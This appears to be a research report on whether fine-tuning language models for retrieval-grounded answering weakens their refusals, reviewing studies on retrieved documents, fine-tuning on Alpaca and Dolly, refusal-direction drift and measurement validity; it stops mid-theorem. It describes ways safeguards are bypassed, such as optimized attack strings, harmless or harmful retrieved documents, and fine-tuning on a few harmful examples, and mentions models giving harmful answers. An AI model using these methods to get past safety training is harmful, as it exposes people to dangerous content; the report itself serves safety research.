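# Does Fine-Tuning for Retrieval-Grounded Answering Weaken a Model's Refusals?

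## Grounded answering, refusal, and how a regression would be measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes its answer from them. This lets a developer have a chat model answer from company files or recent news without retraining the model, and it reduces invented facts. The chat model has usually already had safety training, so it declines requests for things like bomb-making instructions.

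Chat models do not always answer only from the documents they are given. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, gave eleven models harmless factual questions together with five irrelevant paragraphs picked at random from Wikipedia. A model that relied only on those paragraphs would have got nothing right. Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% of the questions correctly and Meta's Llama-2-70B 21.1%, so they drew on parametric knowledge, the facts stored in a model's weights. Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 1.9%.

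A developer who wants answers drawn only from the documents therefore has a reason to train the model further. The training data may pair documents with questions and answers. It may also use documents altered to state something false (counterfactual contexts), where the expected answer is the false one. Some developers instead use reinforcement learning with a search tool. These are all forms of grounding fine-tuning, and none of them needs to include harmful requests. The questions are whether the model still refuses harmful requests afterwards and, if it does not, whether the developer can preserve both grounding and refusals by adding safety examples to the training data.

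The worry comes from other kinds of fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) treats the loss of refusal after domain-specific training as a known effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even harmless instruction data can cause it. Whether training on documents does the same has to be tested separately.

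### The prompt and the training

A grounded prompt combines an instruction, documents and a question. An and colleagues write the answer as $r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q)$, where $G$ is the model, $i$ the instruction, $D_k$ the $k$ retrieved documents, $q$ the question, and $\oplus$ the template that joins them. Their instruction reads "Answer the following question. You should only use the following documents." For the comparison without documents, they kept the wording as close as they could but told the model to use only its own knowledge. The two conditions therefore differ in both the documents and the instruction, and a change in behavior could come from either.

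Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, it looks for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the aligned model, $s_i$ for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), $u_i$ for the user's message and $a_i$ for the target answer. In grounding fine-tuning, $u_i$ contains the documents and the question. The sum covers only the $m$ training examples. If none of them contains a harmful request, the loss does not rise when the model stops refusing such requests, so whether it keeps refusing them depends on how much the weight change happens to disturb that behavior.

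Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define a loss that compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model before DPO. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much likelier training has made that answer. The loss is then

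$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\beta$ a positive constant, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the training pairs, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For grounding, $y_w$ could be an answer that follows the document and $y_l$ one that contradicts it from memory.

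At the start, the two models are identical, $\rho$ is zero for both answers, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The term inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its reference copy. The loss does this only on the training prompts, so it does not directly protect refusals of requests that are missing from the data.

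Refusal training uses the same methods on different data, pairing harmful requests with refusals as the desired response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. The resulting behavior was brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave full firing-circuit details for a pyrotechnic charge when the question was worded neutrally, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more malicious, although both versions asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward $r = h \cdot s$, the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, but a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details can still get a high one.

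A model fine-tuned for retrieval-grounded answering may respond to a harmful request without refusing it or giving a harmful answer. Counting missing refusals would wrongly treat that response as a regression, so it is better to count harmful answers.

### Refusal and abstention

Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful, while abstention means declining to answer because the supplied documents do not contain the answer. For example, if a user asks for the name of a company's chief executive and the retrieved report does not include it, the model should abstain, even though the request is harmless.

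Published work does not keep "refusal" and "abstention" separate. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the source of the missing chief executive example, uses "selective refusal" for declining to answer because the documents are defective. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) counts refusing because of potential harm as a form of abstention. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) has the distinction in its title, but its basic detector returns 1 whenever an output indicates a refusal to comply, whatever the reason.

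The same model can decline the same harmful question because it is unwilling to help or because its documents lack the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked Microsoft's Phi-4 what method a text called *Harassment Architecture* describes for causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, the model apologized and called the request inappropriate and unsafe. With randomly chosen documents about gardening, it apologized and replied that the documents did not mention the subject. Both replies are harmless, but only the reply without documents is evidence that the model was unwilling to help. A grader that checks for an apology or the absence of harmful content gives both the same score.

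This confusion can make a model that reads documents poorly look safe. An and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-7B gave few harmful answers with or without documents. But when they tested it on harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it declined 22.2% of them, while none of the other ten models declined more than 4.7%. Gemma-7B often wrongly treated the documents as irrelevant. A grader can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe a response from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B that began by noting that the documents lacked the information, then listed steps for dispersing a chemical agent anyway. A grader that read only the first sentence would have counted this response as safe.

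Refusal and abstention may also be connected inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: an unanswerable question, a harmful request, and an acceptable counterpart to each. For both abstention and refusal, they computed the average difference in the model's internal activations between the prompts and their counterparts. In six models the two differences pointed in similar directions, with a peak cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 (1 would mean identical directions). A simple classifier trained to tell harmful requests from their counterparts also separated unanswerable questions from theirs with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on unanswerable questions and their counterparts separated harmful requests from theirs with only 58 to 63% accuracy.

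Son and colleagues' unanswerable questions concern things that do not exist or that nobody can verify, rather than gaps in a supplied document, so applying their result to grounded answering is an inference. If it does apply, a training set in which the supplied document answers every question might weaken refusal too, since it teaches the model never to decline. A set with many abstentions might strengthen it. Son and colleagues tested neither, but they found that the order of training matters. When they taught the models to decline unanswerable questions after safety training, refusal rates stayed high but general capability fell substantially.

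### Four cells

Researchers usually measure harmful behavior by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, written here as $U$. Even a plainly worded harmful question counts as an attack. Measuring the effect of grounding fine-tuning requires $U$ before and after the training, each time with and without documents in the prompt. The numbers below are invented.

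| Harmful answers, $U$ (invented numbers) | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before grounding fine-tuning | 1% | 9% |
| After grounding fine-tuning | 4% | 20% |

The training effect without documents is

$$E_{\text{none}} = U_{\text{after, none}} - U_{\text{before, none}} = 4 - 1 = 3 \text{ points}$$

and the training effect with documents is

$$E_{\text{docs}} = U_{\text{after, docs}} - U_{\text{before, docs}} = 20 - 9 = 11 \text{ points}$$

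Their difference, $E_{\text{docs}} - E_{\text{none}} = 8$ points, is the extra harm that training does when documents are present. A positive training effect in either column is a safety regression. A developer who tested this hypothetical model only with bare questions would report a rise of 3 points and miss the rise of 11 with documents, which is how people will use the model. A developer who tested only the finished model, with and without documents, would find a gap of 16 points and might attribute all of it to the training, although 8 points existed before. Real models can also have a gap before training. An and colleagues measured a rise from 0.3% to 9.2% in Llama-3-8B when they added documents to the prompt.

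The four rates should appear alongside the differences, because the condition with the larger difference can have the smaller ratio. Training multiplied the rate of harmful answers by 4 without documents and by only about 2.2 with them.

Sample size also affects how precisely a regression can be measured. The test set of Qi and colleagues has 330 harmful instructions, so one percentage point is three or four answers. With 330 questions in each of the four cells, and treating the cells as independent, the 95% interval around the 8-point difference would run from roughly 2 to 14 points. Using the same questions in all four cells and comparing the results question by question would normally narrow the interval.

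*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. One is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities must be comparable. For instance, An and colleagues report one rate over single attempts and another that counts a question as a success for the attacker if any of five attempts works. Subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. In the four-cell design, coherence requires the same questions, number of attempts and sampling settings in all four cells.

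The other condition is that the measurement is valid, which here depends mostly on the judge, usually another language model that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three such judges using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance. Agreement between pairs of judges was moderate to substantial (0.66, 0.48 and 0.47), though the broad trends were similar whichever judge they used. Subtracting one rate from another would partly cancel a constant error in the judge, but not an error that depends on the style of the answer, and grounding fine-tuning changes style.

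"With documents" also covers several situations. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separate documents that contain the harmful answer, documents on the same topic that lack it, and random harmless ones. If training teaches a model to abstain more reliably, it may give fewer harmful answers when the documents are random, even though it is no less willing to help. If training instead makes the model better at finding answers in documents, it may give more harmful answers when the documents contain them. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to label the reason for each refusal and also measure accuracy on harmless questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to label the reasons, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators 85% of the time.

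### Faithfulness and over-refusal

A model that declines everything has a $U$ of zero but is useless. Showing that grounding and refusal both survive therefore requires two more measurements, each taken before and after training. The first is faithfulness, which is how accurately an answer reflects the supplied document, whether or not the document is true. If faithfulness doesn't improve, the training has failed. Correct answers alone are weak evidence of faithfulness because the model may already know them, so researchers test with random or counterfactual documents.

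The other is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines because they resemble harmful ones. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that retrieval can add to it, because harmful text in the retrieved documents can make a model refuse a harmless question. Over-refusal therefore also needs measuring with and without documents. Developers already report it separately from harmful answers. For Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reports one rate for harmless responses to harmful requests and another for over-refusal of benign ones. Abstaining when the retrieved documents contain the answer is a different fault and needs its own count. In the RefusalBench tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined more than 60% of answerable questions.

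Safety data would then count as a success if the fine-tuned model were more faithful than the original but gave no more harmful answers and refused no more harmless requests, with or without documents.

No published study appears to fill all four cells for a safety-trained model that its developers then fine-tuned on document questions or counterfactual documents. Qi and colleagues compare models before and after fine-tuning, but they fine-tune on general instruction data and test without documents. An and colleagues, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser, vary the documents but do not train the models. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, test the same models before and after training them to search and answer. However, the search tool is available throughout, and each model writes its own queries, so the documents can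 differ between the untrained and trained versions.

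## Retrieved documents change refusals before any fine-tuning

An and colleagues, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser, together report rates of harmful answers for sixteen models before grounding fine-tuning. These rates fill the top row of the four-cell table. In many of these models, adding documents to the prompt greatly changes the rate of harmful answers. The size and sometimes the direction of the change depend on the model and on what the documents contain, and any effect of fine-tuning is in addition to this change.

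An and colleagues used 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety tests, covering 16 risk categories from malware to political campaigning. For each question, the keyword search method BM25 picked the five best-matching paragraphs from about 20 million in English Wikipedia. Eleven models then answered every question in three ways: from their own knowledge, from the documents only, and from both. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier trained by Meta, labeled the answers safe or unsafe. Its labels matched those of a second automated judge 85% of the time.

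Llama Guard 2 was given the question and the answer but not the documents, which was sensible. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five such judges, including Llama Guard 2, and found that adding harmless retrieved documents to their input changed about 8% of their verdicts on answers. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 64% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Errors on that scale could hide a rise of several points or create a false one.

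### Harmful answers from harmless documents

Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when given documents. The rates of unsafe answers were nearly the same whether the prompt told the model to use only the documents or to use its own knowledge as well, so the instruction to use only the documents is unlikely to have caused the increase.

The documents were mostly harmless. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B flagged it as containing a harmful answer to the question, then removed false alarms by hand. By this test, 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

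| Unsafe answers in An and colleagues' tests | No documents | Documents without a harmful answer | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

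Llama-3-8B's overall rate of unsafe answers is the average of its two document columns, weighted by how often each kind of set came up: $0.947 \times 7.9 + 0.053 \times 31.5 \approx 9.2\%$. Harmless sets account for 82% of the model's unsafe answers because they were so much more common.

The two automated judges may have missed some harmful documents, because a document counted as unsafe only if both agreed. But misses alone are unlikely to explain the result. If Llama-3-8B's rate was 0.3% with truly harmless documents and 31.5% with harmful documents the judges missed, about a quarter of the supposedly harmless sets would have to contain harmful answers to produce a rate of 7.9%.

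The last three models in the table show little or no increase with harmless documents, for different reasons. Claude-3.5-Sonnet kept refusing. Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B without its safety alignment, already refused few harmful questions without documents. Gemma-7B's rate is low partly because it reads documents poorly.

Most of the questions for which Wikipedia supplied a harmful answer were about malware, so the last column doesn't separate the effect of a harmful document from the effect of the subject.

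One of An and colleagues' examples shows how a harmless document can lead to a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B refused to write a guide to evading the police in a car chase, but wrote it after receiving five paragraphs that included a history of car chases, a law review discussion of police tactics and an account of Spitfires escaping German fighters. Most of the advice was not in the paragraphs. The model based one point on a passage about how police track fleeing cars, which it turned into a suggestion for getting away.

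Llama-3-8B normally keeps close to its documents. When given random paragraphs, it answered only 0.3% of harmless questions correctly from memory, the lowest rate of the eleven models. But it still filled the car-chase guide with material from memory, so a good faithfulness score on harmless questions doesn't guarantee that a model will stick to its documents when the request is harmful.

Even a single retrieved paragraph changed the models' behavior, and more paragraphs tended to produce more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

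Documents can also defeat some attacks. An and colleagues took 50 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B refused both with and without documents, and used two automated methods to find text strings that would make the model comply when added to the request. Most of the strings that worked without documents failed when documents were present. Strings optimized with documents in the prompt worked better, but they lost some of their effect because adding them to the request changed which paragraphs the search returned. A test that reuses strings found without documents would therefore understate how vulnerable the model is when documents are present.

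### Why documents might weaken refusals

An and colleagues suspect that the cause is a mismatch with safety training, which mostly uses prompts without documents. A retrieval prompt instructs the model to synthesize information from sources, and relevant sources may make the topic look acceptable. Under this hypothesis, once the model starts answering, it also draws on its own knowledge to make the answer as helpful as possible. An and colleagues did not test the hypothesis by changing a model's safety training or examining its internal workings. They also left out models trained specifically for retrieval, such as Cohere's Command R, which would have been the most relevant to this report.

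Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, offer a different explanation, which they call topical activation. They propose that text about a harmful subject brings up related knowledge the model already has, even if the text is harmless or argues against the harmful act. They pasted web pages on the subject of each harmful request into the prompts of eight open models and scored the responses from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.47 with one, and every model's score went up. When the models fetched the page with a tool instead, pages opposing the harmful act still raised the average to 2.25, while pages on unrelated subjects left it at 1.72.

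The two explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions about irrelevant documents. Irrelevant documents should weaken refusal if being asked to work from sources is enough to weaken it, but not if the effect depends on the documents' topic.

### The same question with four sets of documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested this by asking the same questions with different documents. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write questions that could be answered from Wikipedia articles containing usable harmful information. They used a balanced set of 346 questions in 20 categories, including explosives, fraud and self-harm. They put each question to five open models without documents, with the one article that holds the answer, with on-topic articles that lack it (nearly always three), and with up to three random harmless articles.

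A language model checked that the on-topic articles did not answer the questions. A response counted as harmful if at least two of the three automated judges labeled it unsafe.

All five models gave the most harmful answers when the documents contained the answer and the fewest when the documents were random. With on-topic documents, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B gave about as many harmful answers as they did without documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, but its rate stayed very low. Only Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more.

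The results with random documents are evidence against the idea that extra text alone weakens refusal, at least at this length, though very long prompts may behave differently. They also fit poorly with a conclusion in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. In that paper, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that models refuse less when they can search, and judged the drop largely independent of the retrieved content. An and colleagues' hypothesis is harder to rule out, because a model may decline when random documents give it nothing to synthesize, even if it has become more willing to help.

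Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured accuracy, which is how often a response conveyed the specific harmful answer in the source article. A response can be accurate without the judges calling it harmful, for instance if it describes a historical crime, and a harmful response can get the specific answer wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy was 15.9% without documents, 17.3% with on-topic documents, and 82.9% with the answer present. Because its rate of harmful answers was also higher with on-topic documents than without any, while its accuracy was almost the same, much of the added harm probably consisted of general or mistaken advice. Its response about dispersing a chemical agent, which listed only broad considerations, fits this explanation.

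The condition with the answer present is close to a worst case, because the model gets a single article and has no irrelevant text to sort through. On harmless questions, the five models scored 82% to 92% when given only relevant text, but 20% to 33% when the useful passages were mixed with distracting ones. A live search system that returns the harmful article alongside several others might therefore produce fewer harmful answers.

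The two studies agree that documents containing a harmful answer are dangerous and that a model's refusals without documents only partly predict its refusals with them. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. Phi-4 fits that pattern, but Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with them, whether it was given documents containing the answer or on-topic ones.

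The two studies differ on relevant documents that lack the answer, which caused large increases in most of An and colleagues' models but in only one of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's. The studies used different models and different judges, either of which could explain the difference, but the type of request may also be important. An and colleagues included writing tasks, such as a speech that misleads the public about climate change, which a model can complete without any particular fact. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content and asked for information found in a specific article. If that article is missing, an instruction to use only the documents is itself a clear reason for the model not to answer.

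Nawal and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their requests also include writing tasks, and they prompt the model to respond based on the page without forbidding other knowledge. Three of their models also appear in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study, and all three became more harmful with a relevant page in the prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 1.97 to 3.03, Llama-3.1-8B from 1.76 to 2.10, and Gemma-3-12B from 2.02 to 2.24. But many of the pages contained at least part of the requested material, so the comparison is not exact. No study has varied the type of request while holding the model and documents fixed.

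These results may not apply to the strongest current models, since none of these studies tested a leading model from late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

### Unwilling or unable

Some of the safety in the random condition comes from models being unable to answer. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, models generally refused for missing information more often with on-topic documents, and more often still with random ones. When the documents contain the answer, missing information is a poor explanation for a refusal, so the refusal is better evidence that the model is unwilling to help.

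The automated labels for these reasons are imperfect. Some responses give both safety and missing information as reasons, such as one from Gemma-3-12B with the explanation that its documents had nothing on worsening nuclear fallout and that the subject was unethical. When human annotators disagreed with a label, they almost always thought the response was not a refusal, because it contained an apology for lacking information followed by an answer. The automated count of refusals for missing information is therefore probably too high.

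Among these five models, those with higher accuracy on harmless questions tended to have lower accuracy on harmful ones when the documents contained the answer ($r = -0.70$). Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result shows that a model can be good at both reading documents and refusing harmful questions.

A model trained to abstain can look safer than it is. Let $p$ be the share of harmful questions for which the search returns a harmful answer. Let $u_A$ be the rate of harmful responses to those questions and $u_N$ the rate for the rest. The overall rate with documents is

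$$U_{\text{docs}} = p\,u_A + (1-p)\,u_N$$

For Llama-3-8B in An and colleagues' tests, $p$ was 5.3%, $u_A$ was 31.5% and $u_N$ was 7.9%, for an overall rate of 9.2%. Suppose grounding fine-tuning teaches the model to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, so that $u_N$ falls to zero, but also doubles $u_A$ to 63%. The overall rate falls to 3.3%. A developer testing on Wikipedia would see an improvement of almost 6 points, even though the model had become twice as likely to give a harmful answer when the documents contained one.

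The effect of the same training on the overall rate depends heavily on the collection of documents. If half of the searches returned a harmful answer, the rate would rise from about 20% to about 32%. With these numbers, training raises the overall rate whenever $p$ is above roughly 20%. A developer would have to report $u_A$ and $u_N$ separately, before and after training, to detect the change regardless of the collection.

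## Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly: how harmless data weakens refusal

The rates in the previous section come from models as their developers released them. Most of what researchers know about how further training affects refusals comes from two general instruction datasets whose content is nearly all harmless. Alpaca pairs about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 instructions with answers written by people.

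Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on each dataset for one epoch (a single pass through the data). They gave each model their 330 harmful instructions before and after training, with the same system prompt both times. GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

| Most harmful answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
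| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

For Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, that is a rise from 1 to 53 harmful answers out of 330. Deliberate attacks weaken refusals far more. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers to 88.8%. With harmless data, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, but extra epochs did not always. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected.

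Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. Later researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms and found that safety scores after fine-tuning are less reliable than they look.

### How reliable the scores are

Two training runs on the same data can produce models with quite different safety scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined 150 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on a sample of Alpaca of the same size, with five random seeds each, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs.

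After fine-tuning, every combination of model and dataset fulfilled substantially more of the 440 harmful requests in a test called SORRY-Bench, but the size of the increase varied. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. That 9-point spread is three times the training effect without documents in the invented four-cell table. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average rate but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

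The choice of judge can even reverse the trend. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions. They used Llama Guard 3 to label whether each answer was harmful and the SORRY-Bench judge to label whether it complied with the request. Between the first and fifth epochs of training Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, the model's rate of harmful answers fell while its compliance rose overall.

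The choice of judge may explain why two studies disagree about longer training. Fraser and colleagues used the SORRY-Bench judge and found that extra epochs left the damage the same or made it worse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues relied mainly on Llama Guard and found that safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then recovered. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the judge may not be the only cause.

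The measured effect also depends on the test questions. After training on math problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of clearly malicious questions from another benchmark.

Training on very short answers can make harmfulness measurements misleading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. Some of these models then answered harmful questions with single characters, and Llama Guard labeled many of those replies unsafe. Qwen3-4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, but this is poor evidence that the model had become more willing to help with harmful requests.

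Another of their datasets, BoolQ, is a simple kind of grounding data. Each prompt contains a passage and a question, and the answer is True or False. Training on it raised the measured rate from 5.1% to 7.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it from 27.0% to 5.2% in Qwen3-4B. Both changes are hard to interpret. For example, one Llama-3.1-8B checkpoint replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labeled the reply unsafe.

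Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, so that readers can spot incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the training task. For fine-tuning on retrieval-grounded answering, that would mean testing with documents in the prompt.

In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the rise after Alpaca and Dolly was much larger than the variation between seeds, so it is almost certainly real for those models. Its size is much less certain. With other training data, whether there is a rise or a fall can depend on the test.

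### Drift of refusal representations

One proposed mechanism is that training disturbs the internal signals behind refusal. As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Earlier research found that a small number of directions in this space are involved in refusal. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, took these directions from the original model, arranged them as the columns of a matrix $B_0$, and measured how strongly harmful requests activated them during training. Their alignment measure simplifies to

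$$A = \frac{\lVert B_0^{\top} h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

because the columns of $B_0$ are perpendicular and have length 1. $A$ is 1 if the hidden state lies entirely within the refusal directions and 0 if it has no component there.

Over 1,000 steps of training Llama-3.1-8B, $A$ fell from 0.91 to 0.63, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%, and the refusal directions rotated away from their original positions. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri do not name the training data for this run, and their other drift measurements come from training on ten harmful examples. They also fine-tuned the same model on OpenOrca, a harmless instruction dataset, and found attack success rates of 34.5% to 39.5% on three tests, but they reported no drift measurements for that run.

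An experiment that limited the drift gives better evidence that drift contributes to the loss of refusals. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri used a training method that edits hidden states and added a penalty for edits along the refusal directions. The attack success rate reached 41% without the penalty and 12% with a moderate one, while the score for useful tasks fell slightly, from 0.781 to 0.772.

### Movement toward compliance

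A model fine-tuned on harmless data may answer harmful requests even if it still distinguishes them from harmless ones. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B still made this distinction after such fine-tuning, since its hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups. However, the hidden states for harmful prompts had moved along what the researchers call the compliance direction. They calculated this direction from 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, by subtracting the average hidden state of the refusals from that of the harmful answers.

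They then used the direction, $v$, to predict which training examples would do the most damage. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y'$, the score is

$$\text{shift}(x) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big) \cdot v$$

where $y$ is the answer the original model would give and $h$ is the hidden state averaged over an answer. A high score means that the training answer lies further toward compliance than the model's own answer. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues estimated $h(y)$ from the last token of the prompt.

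They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 examples with the highest scores, the 1,000 with the lowest, or 1,000 random ones. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests.

| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 random | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 highest-scoring | 63.8% | 91.0% |
| 1,000 lowest-scoring | 1.5% | 2.0% |

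Training on the lowest-scoring examples made the model safer than it was originally. But the high- and low-scoring sets also differed in answer length and type of task, so this experiment does not isolate the compliance direction as the cause. The high-scoring examples were also not all harmless, since one from Dolly explains how to fake a fever to get out of school.

The finding most relevant to grounded answering is that the low-scoring examples in Dolly were mostly classification, information extraction and closed question answering, in which the answer comes from a supplied passage. One such example consists of a Wikipedia paragraph about a biologist and a question about his main research interest. The high-scoring examples had longer answers and included far more brainstorming and open questions. This suggests that short answers taken from documents may be among the safest training data.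 However, Zhang and colleagues selected examples by score, not by category, so they did not test the effect of training only on closed questions.

### Similarity between safety data and task data

The damage may also depend on how closely the new data resembles the original safety training data. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained their own safe models from Llama-2 base models. They picked safety examples whose hidden states were most or least similar to those of the task they would train on next. They expected similar safety data to produce refusals that covered only a narrow range of text and so were easy to overwrite.

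The results support this only modestly. After training on 5,000 safety examples and then on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 44.7% of test questions if the safety data was similar to Alpaca and 39.7% if it was dissimilar. The largest gap, 10.3 points, came from the 13-billion-parameter model after training on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries (80.3% against 70.0%). But before this later training, models with similar safety data were already less safe by about 6 points on average, and this difference may explain much of the gap. Random safety data should give results in between, but it sometimes did worse than both.

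Like grounded answering, SAMSum trains a model to work from supplied text. Even with the full set of about 7,700 safety examples, training on SAMSum raised the smaller model's rate of harmful answers from 3.3% to 29.7%. The study's own models had much less safety training than a commercial chat model, so the size of the rise may not carry over to one. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that training on supplied text is harmless.

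### The context-overlap theorem

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes overlap mathematically for the case where a developer mixes safety data into the task data. Training then minimizes $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the safety data.

The theorem assumes that log-probabilities are bounded, that the model can represent the desired answers to every prompt, and that training finds the exact minimum. Let $G_{\text{task}}$ be the amount by which the trained model's task loss exceeds the best possible loss. Then

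$$G_{\text{task}} \le \lambda \sum_{x \in \text{both}} p_{\text{safe}}(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mu_{\text{safe}}(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big)$$

The sum covers prompts that occur in both datasets, $p_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety data, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two datasets' answers to $x$ differ.

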